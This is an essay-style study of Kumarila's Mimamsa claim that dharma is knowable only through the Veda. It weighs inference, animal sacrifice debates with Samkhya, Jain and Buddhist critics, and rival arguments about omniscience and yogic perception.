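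This last step is less convincing, because it shows only that presumption is redundant for people who already accept the Veda. A Buddhist who accepted the argument from unequal births could still say that he knows from it that past acts have unseen results. Dixit says that Kumarila is "forced to concede" that people can posit something of the kind. The Mimamsa claim is therefore more secure about which acts are dharma than about whether there is any dharma at all. The concession may be too generous, because visible causes explain much of the inequality. A child born to wealth, for example, usually has wealthy parents. Believers in rebirth would ask why he was born to those parents and not to others, but a Charvaka would not think the question needed an answer.

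Non-perception, the remaining means of knowledge, cannot settle whether dharma exists. A person knows that there is no jar on the floor because he would see the jar if it were there. He would not see dharma even if it existed, so his failure to see it is not evidence that it doesn't exist. If Kumarila is right about perception, a sceptic cannot argue that there is no dharma merely because nobody has ever perceived it.

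### Unobservable things in science

Kumarila's argument can seem wrong because it appears to rule out inferring things that nobody has perceived, and scientists have learned a great deal this way. Chemists inferred that atoms exist long before anyone could make an image of one, and physicists infer particles from the tracks they leave in a detector.

Kumarila held that people can know about things they cannot perceive. Dixit sorts the contents of Kumarila's world by how people know them. People perceive physical things through the outer senses, and their own pleasures and pains through an inner sense, the *manas*. Through presumption, they know of capacities that no sense can detect, such as the power a fire must have to burn things. They know dharma through the Veda. Dixit adds that Kumarila sometimes writes as though presumption served only to posit a capacity in a cause. Kumarila would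 have had no objection in principle to a physicist who explained a visible track by an invisible particle.

A physicist can posit an unseen particle to explain a visible track. In the same way, people see fire burn wood and posit a power in the fire to explain the burning. But when a man performs the agnihotra to attain heaven, people see neither the rite's power nor heaven, so they have no observed effect that the power would explain. Chemists would similarly have had no reason to believe in atoms if atoms had no observable effects.

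The objection is stronger against the claim that an inferred cause has no definite character. Physicists change the magnetic field, measure how a particle's track bends and work out the particle's charge and momentum. Where two theories posit different causes, experimenters look for a situation in which the theories predict different results. They have worked out the definite character of many unseen things this way without any testimony about them, so Kumarila's point cannot hold for every unseen cause.

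The argument holds much better for the cases he had in mind. To find out which acts make people rich in their next life, someone would have to know what many people did in this one, trace each of them into the next, and compare their fortunes, which nobody could do. Nor can anyone compare the fates of people who did and did not perform the agnihotra if the difference appears only after death. In these cases, dharma is beyond scientific inquiry because its results are out of reach, not because the potency that produces them is invisible.

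### Learning from many outcomes

Some rites, such as the Kariri for rain and the Chitra for cattle, promise results that people can observe. Suppose people in a district recorded a hundred performances of the Kariri, and rain followed every one. They would have observed both the sign and the thing inferred, which Kumarila says is impossible with dharma.

Such a record would be good evidence on Jayanta's account of inference. According to Shah's *Indian Logic Part 02*, Jayanta held that people establish an invariable connection by finding the sign together with the thing inferred in several cases and never finding the sign without it. He did not require that one cause the other. His examples include sunset and the appearance of the stars, the rise of the full moon and the sea tide, and the rise of the constellation Agastya and the start of autumn.

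Mimamsakas might doubt that the record would ever be so good. As Dixit points out, anyone who asserts an invariable connection has to give it up as soon as someone produces a single counter-case, and one dry week after a Kariri would be enough. But this reply is awkward for a defender of the Veda, who also has to explain the dry week. He can save the promise by saying that the result may come later, as the Chitra's cattle may. Since rain always comes eventually, every performance would then count as a success, and the record would not be evidence for or against the connection.

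He has a better reply in Jayanta's own examples. Sunset always precedes the stars, but nobody thinks it is a means of producing them. Similarly, if rain had always followed the Kariri, people could predict rain from the rite without knowing that the rite brings it, since the priests might perform it only when clouds are gathering. Kumarila holds that an act is dharma insofar as it is a means to a good, so knowing that the good reliably follows the act is not yet knowing dharma.

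But people can often go further than this. The district could choose by lot which dry spells to hold the rite in, then compare the rainfall with and without it. If rain came much more often after the rite, that would be evidence that the rite is a means to rain. Kumarila's regress argument does not show that they could not learn this, because they could observe everything they needed to with the senses. They would not need to see how an offering brings rain, just as people knew that willow bark relieves pain long before anyone knew why.

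The regress argument therefore does not cover rites with visible results. A Mimamsaka could reply that whatever people can establish in this way is no longer dharma, just as Shabara said that digging a tank is not. But then the claim would survive only because he had excluded the exceptions. He could instead say that nobody would have thought of testing the Kariri if the Veda had not mentioned it. That may well be true, but it concerns where people got the idea rather than how they could know it is correct.

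### Bhartrihari on abler reasoners

Bhartrihari, in the *Vakyapadiya*, also holds that reasoning cannot settle what dharma is without tradition, and adds that even the knowledge of seers has tradition behind it. His reasons differ from Kumarila's. The powers of things vary with their condition, place and time, so it is extremely hard to establish anything about them by inference. A substance may lose a known power when combined with another. And when skilled reasoners infer something with great care, more expert reasoners explain it quite differently.

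*Nakamura On Bhartrhari* recounts a story from the commentator Vrishabha that shows how easily an inference can go wrong. Someone tricks a mendicant by pretending to cook. The mendicant concludes that he is about to get a fine meal and waits until he realises that he has made a fool of himself. Vrishabha concludes that an inference is sound only when it does not conflict with perception or tradition. He also offers a stricter version, in which no inference is certain until perception and tradition confirm it.

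Kumarila thinks that we cannot even begin to infer anything about dharma. Bhartrihari thinks such inferences are easy to make but worries that none is final, because a cleverer person can always overturn the last one. If that is a good reason to distrust reasoning about dharma, it seems to be a good reason to distrust reasoning about anything. Jayanta had to answer an opponent who used it against all reasoning, and who compared a man who relies on inference to a blind man who runs along feeling his way with his hand and is sure to stumble. Shah thinks Jayanta could not answer him properly, because Jayanta had based invariable connections only on counting cases.

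Bhartrihari's remark is more persuasive if it applies mainly to matters that nobody can check. The mendicant was wrong, but he knew it by the end of the day. People who disagree about whether there is fire on a mountain can climb up and look, but people who disagree about which rite leads to heaven have only arguments, so the better debater wins whether or not he is right.

Tradition does not remove this problem altogether. Mimamsakas argued for centuries over how to read "one who desires heaven should sacrifice", and skilled reasoners on each side thought they could improve on the other's account. But they at least had the same sentence to interpret, which people who reason about dharma without a text lack.

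### Hume on "is" and "ought"

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made a similar observation in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He complained that writers on morals begin with statements about what is true and then move, without explanation, to statements about what people ought to do. He could not see how the second kind of statement could follow from the first. He also thought that someone who examined all the facts of a wilful murder would not find its wrongness among them.

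The Mimamsaka in Jayanta's dialogue sounds very much like Hume. He says that dharma has the form of an "ought" and has nothing to do with past, present or future, so it would be outrageous to suppose that anyone's eyes could see it. Prabhakara's followers, who held that dharma is a duty, could have agreed with most of Hume's remark.

Kumarila's argument is less like Hume's than the dialogue suggests. "The agnihotra leads to heaven" is a statement about what is the case, and Kumarila's difficulty is that nobody can observe whether it is true. If people could see sacrificers arrive in heaven, they could learn the connection as they learn that smoke comes from fire, and his difficulty would disappear. Hume's difficulty would remain, because people who knew what the rite does could still ask whether anyone ought to perform it.

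The injunction is addressed to "one who desires heaven", and Hume thought the proper use of reason in practical life was to work out how to get what one wants. He thought people learn from experience which means lead to which ends. Mandana holds that they learn this from the Veda where experience cannot teach it. He and Hume disagree about whether a text can supply such information, and their disagreement has little to do with the gap between "is" and "ought".

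Hume and the Mimamsa philosophers disagree completely about where obligation comes from. Hume traced moral judgments to the approval or disapproval people feel when they consider an act. He would have treated the existence of a Vedic command as a fact like any other, and asked how a duty could follow from it. Prabhakara would have answered that nothing has to follow, since a person who understands the command is already aware of the duty. Kumarila rejected the inference that an act is wrong because it is violent. Dixit reports that he held an act to be wrong because the Veda prohibits it. Hume would also have denied that reason alone can get from violence to wrongness, but he thought that people who are horrified by a murder find its wrongness in their own horror and don't need a text to learn of it.

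## Whether benefit and harm reveal dharma

Many people would say that they can tell right from wrong without scripture, because right acts help and wrong acts hurt. If so, anyone who watches how his acts affect others can learn from experience which are dharma and which are its opposite, *adharma*, and does not need Vedic injunctions.

Opponents of the Veda pressed this idea hardest against animal sacrifice. At the jyotishtoma, Shabara's example of dharma, the priests kill an animal for the gods Agni and Soma. The critics argued that whoever causes suffering will suffer himself, so the killing must harm the sacrificer even though the Veda commands it. The Jain writer Somadeva attacked Vedic animal sacrifice in a dialogue between a man named Yashodhara and his mother. *Yasastilaka and Indian culture (Study)* lists the rites he condemned, which include the horse sacrifice, the Kariri for rain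 and the Pundarika, at which the priests reportedly killed an elephant.

*Sambodhi 1973 Vol 02* (Malvania and Bhayani, 1973) quotes an older Jain argument against killing. A teacher asks those who defend violence whether pain is pleasant or unpleasant to them. They have to answer that it is unpleasant, and he points out that all other living beings find it so too. This implies that no one should kill them, and the argument doesn't rely on any prediction about what will happen to the killer.

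Kumarila answers the critics near the end of his chapter on aphorism 1.1.2, which Kataoka (2011) edited and translated in *Kumārila on Truth, Omniscience and Killing*. David (2012), reviewing Kataoka's work in *Nouvelles tendances dans l'étude de la Mīmāṃsā*, remarks that Shabara's short and sober comment on the aphorism gives readers little reason to expect Kumarila's 286 verses on it, with their long polemic against Buddhists and Jains.

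### Kumarila's answer

When a man kills an animal, onlookers see the animal in pain, but they do not see the killer in pain. Often they see the reverse, since a hunter who brings down a deer is usually pleased. Kumarila concludes that the victim's pain is no sign of future pain for the killer. Nobody has followed a killer into his next life to observe a connection between the two. (Inferring the connection from something else would start the regress that Kumarila uses against all inferences about dharma.)

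A critic might fill the gap with the general principle that people eventually receive what they give to others. Kumarila replies by applying the critic's standard to other acts. If benefit made an act dharma and harm made it adharma, silently reciting a mantra and drinking liquor would be neither, because they don't benefit or harm anyone else. A student who slept with his teacher's wife would gain great merit, because he had given her pleasure. Yet the law books count drinking liquor and adultery with a teacher's wife among the gravest sins.

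The critic could object that the act does hurt someone, because the student's conscience troubles him. Kumarila grants that the student may feel distress, but asks why he should. A man who judges acts by visible benefit and harm rather than by prohibitions has no reason to feel guilty about an act that visibly hurts nobody. If he does feel guilty, he must already think the act wrong, so he cannot have learned that it is wrong from his guilt. Kumarila adds that a foreigner who knows nothing of the scriptures feels no such distress, and on the critic's account he would do no wrong. Kumarila concludes that people who want to know dharma and adharma should set benefit and harm aside and look for injunctions and prohibitions.

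People who judge a killing by its effect on the victim can still reach opposite verdicts. A commentary on Manu in *02 dharmasrotaH* mentions some who hold that all killing is meritorious because death frees a creature from the troubles of life, and others who hold that killing animals at a soma sacrifice is sinful. The commentator rejects both views as contrary to the Veda. The Indologist Wilhelm Halbfass collected texts about people who held the first view, the *samsaramochakas* or "liberators from rebirth", in studies that *Book Reviews* (1987) discusses. To refute the liberators from experience, someone would have to know what happens to an animal after it dies. The animal's struggle to stay alive is not enough evidence, since a patient may also struggle against a treatment that will do him good.

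### The ban on harm and the command to sacrifice

Kumarila could not dismiss the objection to killing as a complaint by outsiders, because Vedic tradition has its own precept, "Do not harm any creature". According to *Book Reviews*, H.-P. Schmidt traced the ideal of non-violence to the Vedic ritualists' worldview, while Halbfass thought it more likely that outside influences contributed. Either way, a Mimamsaka has to reconcile the precept with the command to offer an animal to Agni and Soma.

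The usual solution treats the ban on harm as a general rule and the Vedic command to kill as an exception to it. In a stock example from the Sanskrit grammarians, a host tells his servant to give curds to the brahmins and buttermilk to Kaundinya. Kaundinya is also a brahmin, but the servant understands that he should give him buttermilk instead of curds. In the same way, the ban applies to all killing except what the Veda commands.

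Mimamsakas drew the line there because they distinguished acts done for the sake of the person from acts done for the sake of the sacrifice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Kumarila explains. A butcher kills for his own ends, and so does a man who performs the Shyena to get rid of an enemy. The priests at the jyotishtoma kill because the rite requires it. Kumarila also held that the scriptural ban is the only evidence that killing harms the killer in a later life, so where the ban does not apply, nobody has reason to expect a bad result.

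Shankara, the best-known philosopher of Vedanta, took the same position in his commentary on *Brahma Sutra* 3.1.25, which Thibaut translated in *Brahma Sutras (Shankaracharya)* (1890). The passage concerns souls that return from the moon and, according to scripture, become plants. An opponent suggests that they are born as plants as a punishment for the animals killed in their sacrifices. Shankara replies that they are only enclosed in the plants for a time. Scripture assigns birth as a dog to people of evil conduct, but it does not make evil conduct a condition of life as a plant. He adds that the command to kill in sacrifice is an exception to the general ban on killing, and that each applies in its own sphere.

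Shankara also gives two reasons why people can know right and wrong only from scripture. The first is that the senses cannot perceive them. The second is that an act that is right at one place, time and occasion is wrong at another, so nobody could work out a fixed rule. The second reason is a weak argument against judging by consequences. Cutting someone open is wrong in a street fight and right in an operation, and the difference in results explains why. Such variation is a problem only for someone who thinks every act of a given type must have the same value.

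### The Samkhya objection

The Samkhya school taught that people gain liberation by learning to tell spirit from matter. Its philosophers accepted both the Vedic ban on killing and the Vedic command to sacrifice an animal, and denied that either limits the other. Vachaspati Mishra sets out their case in *Tattva Kaumudi*, arguing that a stronger rule sets aside a weaker one only when the two contradict each other, and that these two do not. People learn from the ban that killing produces sin, and from the command that killing the animal helps to complete the sacrifice. The ban doesn't imply that a sacrifice can do without killing, and the command doesn't imply that the killing is free of sin, so the same act can both produce sin and help to complete the sacrifice.

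Vachaspati also argues from grammar that if the command meant both that the killing helps the rite and that it produces no sin, a single sentence would contain two separate assertions. Mimamsakas treated this as a fault in an interpretation, so he is using one of their own principles against them.

On this account the sacrificer still reaches heaven but has to bear some pain there. Vachaspati quotes an early Samkhya teacher, Panchashikha, who called the sin of slaughter ["slightly mixed, remediable and bearable"]. The killing leaves a small apurva of its own, which mixes with the large apurva of the rite. The sacrificer can remove this small apurva by expiation; otherwise he suffers what Vachaspati describes as a spark of the fire of pain amid his happiness. Vachaspati also counts the destruction of grain and seeds against the rite, and concludes that knowledge of the spirit is a better goal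 than heaven.

A Mimamsaka could return to the example of Kaundinya. The servant could give him both curds and buttermilk, yet everyone understands that the buttermilk replaces the curds. So an exception can displace a rule without strictly contradicting it. This is a good answer if the ban on harm is simply a command. But Vachaspati takes the ban as information about an effect, and an exception cannot cancel an effect. If a doctor warns that a drug damages the liver and later prescribes it for a fever, the drug still damages the liver.

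The dispute therefore depends on what injunctions and prohibitions convey. If they convey duties, as Prabhakara thought, he can say that nobody has a duty both to kill the animal and to spare it, so one of the two sentences must override the other. Mandana took injunctions to be about means and ends, so he would naturally read a prohibition as a warning that an act leads to something people do not want. On that reading, Vachaspati's objection is much harder to answer. It is hard for Kumarila to answer too, for the same reason. He can say that only killing for private ends produces sin, but the words "any creature" do not suggest such a limit, so he has to argue for it.

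### The Jain and Buddhist replies

The Jains rejected the Veda's authority, so they did not need to accommodate its commands. Their most systematic reply is in *Syadvada Manjari* (translated by Thomas), Mallishenacharya's commentary on a hymn by the Jain scholar Hemachandra. Hemachandra writes in one verse that hurt does not cause merit even when the Veda ordains it. He compares his opponents to a man who hopes to become king by killing his own son.

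Mallishenacharya begins with the Mimamsa case as he understands it. On this account, butchers and hunters earn demerit because they kill from greed or vice, while killing ordained by the Veda earns merit because it pleases gods, guests and ancestors. The gods show their pleasure by sending rain after the Kariri rite, the guests visibly enjoy their meal, and the ancestors make the family prosper. The Jains ridiculed this, asking, for example, why gods who can enjoy food just by thinking of it would want meat.

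But this defence does not sound much like Kumarila, because it supports sacrifice by pointing to its benefits, and he denied that benefits can show what dharma is. Thomas thinks it unlikely that Mallishenacharya paid much attention to Jaimini's aphorisms or to Shabara, though he probably knew the doctrine through Kumarila and Prabhakara.

Other parts of the reply apply to Kumarila directly. Mallishenacharya argues that an effect is present or absent with its cause, as a pot depends on a lump of clay. Merit does not depend on killing in this way, since people also earn it by giving, austerity and meditation. A Mimamsaka would answer that killing produces merit only when the Veda ordains it, and that other acts can produce merit too. Mallishenacharya then asks what makes the ordained killing special. He rejects the suggestion that the animals do not really die, since anyone can see that they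 do. He also rejects the suggestion that they die without distress, since nobody can read an animal's mind and its cries sound like an appeal for pity. The remaining possibility is that the animals go on to a happy destiny, but in a well-known verse the Charvakas ask why, in that case, the sacrificer does not offer his own father.

These questions work against anyone who defends sacrifice as harmless to the animal. Kumarila can instead admit that the animal dies in pain and gains nothing, because for him only the Veda's command distinguishes this killing from others. Mallishenacharya assumes that a killing could be meritorious only if it spared or benefited the victim, which Kumarila denies.

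In his verse, Hemachandra also attacks the argument from rule and exception. He holds that an exception must serve the same purpose as the rule it limits. A Jain monk may relax his strict rules about accepting food in an emergency, because both the rules and the relaxation protect his life of restraint. But people refrain from harm to avoid a bad rebirth and sacrifice to get heaven or rain, so on his view the command to sacrifice cannot be an exception to the ban on harm. This seems too strict as a general principle. Laws against taking other people's property protect owners, and taxation is an exception to them that serves quite different purposes. Still, the principle reflects a reasonable suspicion of exceptions that suit the people who make them.

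Buddhists also condemned Vedic sacrifice, in texts such as the *Mahavastu*, and they could avoid Kumarila's first argument because in Buddhist ethics the moral quality of an act depends chiefly on the intention behind it. Sobisch reports in *Compassionate Killing* that, according to the commentators on the Pali scriptures and the scholastic texts called Abhidharma, killing always has a moment of aversion at its root, which cannot coincide with compassion. On this view the killer's state of mind makes his act bad, so Buddhists do not need to treat the victim's pain as a sign that it is bad. Likewise, the student who sleeps with his teacher's wife acts badly because he acts from lust, even though he gives her pleasure.

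Kumarila could question this at two points. First, a priest who kills an animal because he believes the rite requires it may feel no hostility towards the animal, and the claim that he must feel some, if only for a moment, needs evidence. Second, even if he does, a Buddhist still has to explain how anyone knows that aversion leads to suffering in a later life. People can observe that hatred makes a man miserable now, but they cannot learn from this what it will do to him after death.

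### How far the counterexamples reach

Kumarila's examples refute the view that an act is right if it pleases the people directly involved and wrong if it hurts them. Few people who judge acts by their consequences would accept so crude a view. They would count the harm to the teacher whom the student deceives, the reluctance of other teachers to take students into their homes, and the effects of heavy drinking on a man's health and family. By this wider measure, adultery with a teacher's wife is wrong and drinking is often wrong. Recitation may do some good by calming the reciter, and if it does not, someone who judges by consequences can say that it has no moral value.

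In that last answer, Kumarila may be assuming what he has to prove. He takes it for granted that recitation is meritorious and that liquor and adultery are sins, but on his own theory people learn such things only from scripture. A Charvaka could reject all of these verdicts, and the examples give him no reason to change his mind. Buddhists and Jains, however, also condemned drinking and sexual misconduct, and Somadeva objected to the Sautramani, another Vedic rite, because its performers drank wine. Kumarila could fairly ask them how visible harm to a victim accounts for all the verdicts they shared with him.

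Kumarila's argument is compatible with some ethics of consequences, because he himself thinks that an act is dharma insofar as it leads to a person's good. He denies only that people can infer its unseen results from the ones they see. Someone who cares about the visible results for their own sake does not need that inference. To them, the animal's pain is a reason not to kill it, whatever happens to the killer afterwards. The old Jain question about whether pain is pleasant relies on this reason, and Kumarila's remark that the killer may not suffer does not answer it. He could treat concern for the animal as Shabara treated digging tanks, as good for others but "not for dharma". He would then have to admit that dharma can require visible harm for the sake of a benefit that nobody can see.

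The argument is much stronger against critics who predict that the sacrificer will suffer in another life. They cannot have learned this by watching animals die, so they need some other source. A Jain would say that the founders of his religion saw such results for themselves.

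## Whether any person can perceive dharma

Jains claimed that the founders of their religion saw for themselves which acts lead to which results, and Buddhists claimed the same for the Buddha. If either claim is true, dharma has a source besides the Veda, and Kumarila gains little by showing that dharma cannot be inferred. Mimamsakas denied that anyone could perceive dharma, though many other people who revered the Veda believed that ancient sages or God had done so. *Mandana Mishra's Excursus on the Buddha's Omniscience* (2020) mentions that the *Nirukta*, an early work on the etymology of Vedic words, describes the Vedic seers as men who had perceived dharma directly.

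Kumarila denied only that a person could perceive dharma. *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2* (Kamlashila and Jha, 1939) contains a verse in which he asks who denies that a person might know other things, since only the knowledge of dharma is at issue. He would not even have objected to a man who knew everything, provided the man used all six means of knowledge and so learned about dharma from the Veda. But Buddhists and Jains said that their teachers *perceived* everything, which would include dharma.

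### People like us

In the *Shlokavarttika*, Kumarila argues against omniscience in three stages. He claims that nobody could perceive everything, that there is no evidence that anyone ever has, and that anyone who did could not have taught others.

The first stage depends on a principle in verse 113, which Jayanta quotes in *I See What I Should Do*. This is the principle that people have always had the same kinds of means of knowledge as today, and have always known the same kinds of things by them. The title of McCrea's *Just like us, just like now* (2009) sums it up. That study examines the tactical side of the Mimamsa rejection of yogic perception, the direct awareness of hidden things that people were said to gain by mental training. If perception today depends on the senses meeting something present, then it did for the Buddha too, and he could not have seen what an act would bring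 about in a later life.

Because of this principle, Mimamsakas don't have to investigate the Buddha's life or show that he was dishonest. Unless someone gives them a reason to think that perception once worked differently, they can assume that he saw what anyone else in his place would have seen. The drawback is that the principle applies equally to the Vedic seers.

Opponents pointed out that some people and animals perceive far more than others. Kumarila agreed, but held that a faculty can improve only within its own range. A man with excellent eyesight sees smaller or more distant things, but he does not see sounds. If one faculty could grasp everything, Kumarila argued, people could taste flavours with their eyes. He made the same point about learning. In verses that Kamlashila and Jha include, a grammarian may be very good at telling correct words from incorrect ones but unable to predict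 an eclipse, and an astronomer who can predict one may not know whether a verb is correct. Likewise, a man who knows the Veda and history superbly cannot visualise apurva.

Practice also has limits within a faculty's range. A man who can jump fifteen feet into the air will never jump eight miles, however much he practises. Jha (1937), in *The Tattvasangraha [with commentary]*, translates Kamalashila, Shantarakshita's pupil and commentator, as explaining that someone too fat to jump two feet may lose weight through exercise and reach fifteen, but hundreds of further attempts won't get him to eight miles. The jump became Kumarila's most famous example, though the example of the grammarian probably supports his argument better. He thinks the relation between a rite and its result is not the kind of thing anyone perceives, unlike something very small or very far away, which sharper senses might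 eventually pick up.

In the second stage, Kumarila asks how anyone could know that a particular person was omniscient. People see no such person now. A Buddhist who relies on the Buddha's own scriptures argues in a circle, because he trusts them only because he believes their author was omniscient. The Buddha's contemporaries could confirm that he answered every question they asked, but they could not confirm that he knew everything unless they were omniscient themselves. Someone else would then have to vouch for their omniscience. According to McClintock's *Omniscience and the Rhetoric of Reason*, Shantarakshita and Kamalashila fully accepted that a person who is not omniscient cannot verify that someone else is, though they still defended the Buddha's omniscience.

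### Jayanta's defence of trained insight

Jayanta begins by asking whose perception Kumarila means. If he means the perception of ordinary people, nobody disagrees with him. If he means the perception of sages, he does not believe such perception exists, so his argument has no subject. The Mimamsaka in Jayanta's dialogue says that he is only drawing out what follows from his opponents' own view that perception needs a present object. Jayanta replies that such an argument cannot prove that anything is true. He adds that nobody is in a position to say that no one perceives dharma, since I do not know what you perceive, neither of us knows what a third person perceives, and anyone who knew this about everyone would himself be a sage.

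This is a good answer to the claim that yogic perception is impossible. It is less effective against the principle that other people are like us, because that principle only puts the burden of proof on anyone who says some people are different. The Mimamsaka asks for evidence, and Jayanta starts with differences between faculties. Cats see in the dark, and in the epic *Ramayana* the vulture Sampati sees Rama's captive wife from a hundred miles away. Since perception comes in degrees, Jayanta thinks it can reach a highest degree, at which a sage sees even what is hidden, past or future.

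Kumarila's remark about range seems to answer the example of the cat, which only sees more of what eyes can see. But Jayanta asks how anyone finds out what a faculty's range is. We know that sounds are outside the range of sight because people with working eyes don't see them. To show in the same way that dharma is outside a sage's range, Kumarila would have to find a sage with working faculties who still failed to perceive dharma. He can observe neither the sage's perception nor dharma. This is probably Jayanta's best argument, but it also applies to his own position, because he has no observations to show that dharma is within the range.

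Jayanta says that the body limits how high a person can jump, and asks what would limit the mind. He argues that exercise makes a man jump higher by reducing fat and phlegm, so he stops improving once they are gone. But a student who practises recitation builds up dispositions that make him steadily better at it. Jayanta compares the mind to gold, which a smith purifies little by little in the furnace. He says that partiality and prejudice cloud ordinary people's minds, and that a sage who has removed them through meditation can grasp all things.

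Shantarakshita had already used the example of gold against Kumarila. He argues, in verses that Jha translates, that one jump does not produce the next. Each needs fresh strength and effort, and both are limited. Wisdom and compassion have a lasting basis in the mind, so a person does not have to produce them all over again each time, and further practice adds to what he already has. (In another verse, Shantarakshita seems to reject the example altogether, saying that a man who can jump fifteen feet could learn to jump higher by similar means, in Jha's rendering.)

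They are right that mental skills can accumulate in a way that jumps do not. But a smith who purifies gold only removes impurities, and he has to stop when the gold is pure. The comparison supports the idea that meditation can rid a mind of prejudice, but it supports omniscience only if a mind without prejudice would naturally know everything. Shantarakshita held this view, and he writes in a verse of the *Tattvasangraha* that omniscience follows as soon as the obstacles are gone. Kumarila would say that an unprejudiced man still sees only what is in front of him.

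Jayanta's last piece of evidence comes from ordinary life. A person sometimes thinks, "my brother is coming home tomorrow", and the next day his brother arrives. Jayanta calls this intuition and counts it as a kind of perception by the mind, as long as the person does not doubt it, nothing overrides it, it is connected with its object and its cause is not faulty. The Mimamsaka objects that tomorrow's arrival does not exist yet and so cannot cause anything today. Jayanta answers that the brother exists today, and it is already true of him that he will come. He adds that someone might have this intuition from knowing how often his brother gets hungry.

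That detail makes the intuition sound like a quick guess from past visits, which Kumarila could allow. The man has seen his brother come home before, and by tomorrow evening he will know whether he was right. Dharma is different because nobody has seen a sacrificer reach heaven, and a sage who has an intuition about it cannot check it the next day.

### Dharmakirti's teacher

Dharmakirti avoided many of these problems by requiring less of a teacher. Krasser's *On Dharmakirti's Understanding of pramānabhūta and His Definition of pramāna* describes Dharmakirti's aim as proving that the Buddha, rather than God or the Veda, is the highest authority. But Dharmakirti did not think this required the Buddha to know everything. In verses that Jackson (1991) translates in *Dharmakirti's Attitude Toward Omniscience*, he says that people look for a teacher because they are afraid of being misled by an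 ignorant one. They should therefore ask whether he knows things they can put into practice. Whether he knows how many insects there are in the world is no use to them. If seeing far were enough, Dharmakirti says, we should rely on vultures. He defines an authority as someone who knows what to seek and what to avoid, and how to do both.

Dharmakirti's pupil Devendrabuddhi explained that such a teacher knows the four noble truths, the core of the Buddha's teaching, which concern suffering, its origin, its cessation and the path to its cessation. Devendrabuddhi thought that the Buddha would still be an authority even if nobody could perceive anything beyond the senses. Jackson takes this to be Dharmakirti's view as well, partly because of a story that Dharmakirti destroyed two drafts of Devendrabuddhi's commentary before he approved the third. The later commentator Prajnakaragupta seems to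 have conflated authority with omniscience again.

On this view, no one needs to verify that the Buddha knew everything. This brings Dharmakirti close to Kumarila, who also cared only whether a person could know what to do, but they still disagree about whether anyone can. People can observe some of what the four truths describe, such as the misery that craving causes. But they cannot observe that a man who stops craving will not be born again, any more than they can observe that a sacrificer goes to heaven. A teacher who knew only the observable part would be useful, but Kumarila could accept everything he taught as advice with a visible purpose, like advice to dig a tank, rather than as dharma.

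Dharmakirti thought that the Buddha knew all four truths by yogic perception. On his account, the meditator first learns about something from scripture and establishes it by reasoning. He then dwells on it until he sees it, as vividly as if it were in front of him.

### Knowing everything at once

Later members of Dharmakirti's school wanted to show that the Buddha was more than a practical teacher. Shantarakshita and Kamalashila set out to prove that his omniscience was possible, as did their contemporary Shubhagupta, whose verses Saccone (2023) counts among the earliest works on the subject.

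In *Knowing All through Knowing One*, McClintock (2000) reconstructs their argument from an older Buddhist idea. Madhyamaka Buddhists held that all things are empty, meaning that nothing exists independently or has a nature wholly its own, and that one thing's emptiness is no different from another's. Someone who sees that one thing is empty therefore knows that everything is, just as someone who tastes a drop of seawater knows that the whole sea is salty. But that person has learned only this one fact about everything, and nothing else about those things.

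Two otherwise unknown critics, Samata and Yajnata, objected that someone who understands all things through a nature they share does not know what each of them is like. Shantarakshita asserted the opposite in almost the same words. He reasoned that emptiness is only the absence of something from particular things and does not exist apart from them, so a person cannot perceive the emptiness without perceiving the things. Kamalashila added that whatever people meditate on can appear to them clearly and all at once, as an absent woman appears to a lovesick man. He concluded that all things could appear to the Buddha, who had meditated on their emptiness.

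McClintock says this looks like a logical trick. The meditator starts with "all things" as an idea in his mind and is supposed to end up perceiving every actual thing. She thinks the two Buddhists did not make this mistake, though they may have been content to dazzle some readers with it. On her reading, the particular thing the meditator perceives is his own mental image of "all things", and he counts as omniscient because he has seen its emptiness and rid himself of ignorance.

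If she is right, the argument is sounder but no longer counts against Kumarila's claim. A person could see that the agnihotra, the milk and the sacrificer are all empty without learning whether the rite leads to heaven. Shantarakshita needs the Buddha to know such things, because he also describes an omniscient person as one who knows acts together with their causes and results. But the meditation on emptiness does not explain how the Buddha would learn them.

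The Jain philosopher Samantabhadra argued in the *Aptamimamsa* that minute, hidden and distant things must be perceptible to someone, because people can infer them. For example, a man in a valley infers that there is a fire on the mountain, and someone standing beside the fire sees it. A Mimamsaka need not accept the rule that whatever can be inferred can also be perceived by someone. People can infer that fire has a power to burn although, in Kumarila's view, nobody ever perceives that power. Mimamsakas also hold that nobody can infer dharma, so the argument would not apply to dharma even if the rule were true.

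Kumarila also answered an argument that everything in the world must be perceptible. In *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2* he objects that one person's omniscience cannot make another person's words true. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that someone is omniscient, and a Jain and a Buddhist could each claim that this was his own teacher. Kumarila gave little space to the Jain doctrine that a soul has unlimited knowledge by nature and recovers it, without the senses, when it is free of karma. He said that people could not establish such knowledge without the Jain scriptures, or the scriptures without such knowledge, and that there was no familiar human example of it.

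### Mandana's later critique

Mandana Mishra agreed with Kumarila's conclusion but discarded most of his arguments. In the *Vidhiviveka* he accepts Dharmakirti's view that failing to perceive something proves its absence only if we would have perceived it had it been there. We can therefore rule out a jar on the floor by looking, but not a ghost or an omniscient person who lived long ago. Only someone who had seen everything could know that nobody has ever perceived such a person.

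*Mandana Mishra's Excursus on the Buddha's Omniscience* shows that Mandana used a form of argument that Dharmakirti also accepted. An effect cannot occur without its cause, so there can be no smoke where there is no fire. Mandana therefore looked for something that could cause a person to be aware of all things, and considered the senses, the mind and meditation.

He allows that someone's eyes might be good enough to see things at any distance, of any size and in any number, but they could not see what does not exist yet or no longer exists. Some philosophers thought that the eye reaches out to its object, and others that the object affects the eye from a distance, but neither can happen when the object does not exist.

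Mandana denies that the mind can perceive dharma, though it seems more promising than the senses because people think about the past and future and dream of things they have never seen. He argues that the mind depends on the senses for its knowledge of the outside world. Otherwise, a man who lost his sight could still see with his mind, and nobody would be blind. Jayanta later gave "ketaki flowers are fragrant" and "sugar is sweet" as examples of what the mind perceives, but these tend to support Mandana, because people who know such things have usually smelled the flowers and tasted the sugar.

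Finally, a person has to meditate on something he has heard about or inferred, and his vision will be true or false depending on whether what he heard or inferred was true. Mandana concludes that meditation makes knowledge more vivid but is not a separate means of knowledge. If a monk learns from a sermon that generosity leads to a good rebirth and meditates on this for twenty years, his only evidence for it is still the sermon.

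The argument about the senses may have a gap. Mandana grants that a sage might see things at any distance. If heaven is a place, the sage could watch dead sacrificers arriving there today, remember who had performed the agnihotra, and gradually learn the connection between the rite and heaven, as other people learn the connection between smoke and fire. He would need to see only present things. A Mimamsaka could reply that heaven is a state of happiness, and that even the sharpest eyes cannot see another person's happiness. Even so, Mandana needs more than the argument that the senses perceive only what is present.

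### Whether anyone can prove that yogic perception is possible

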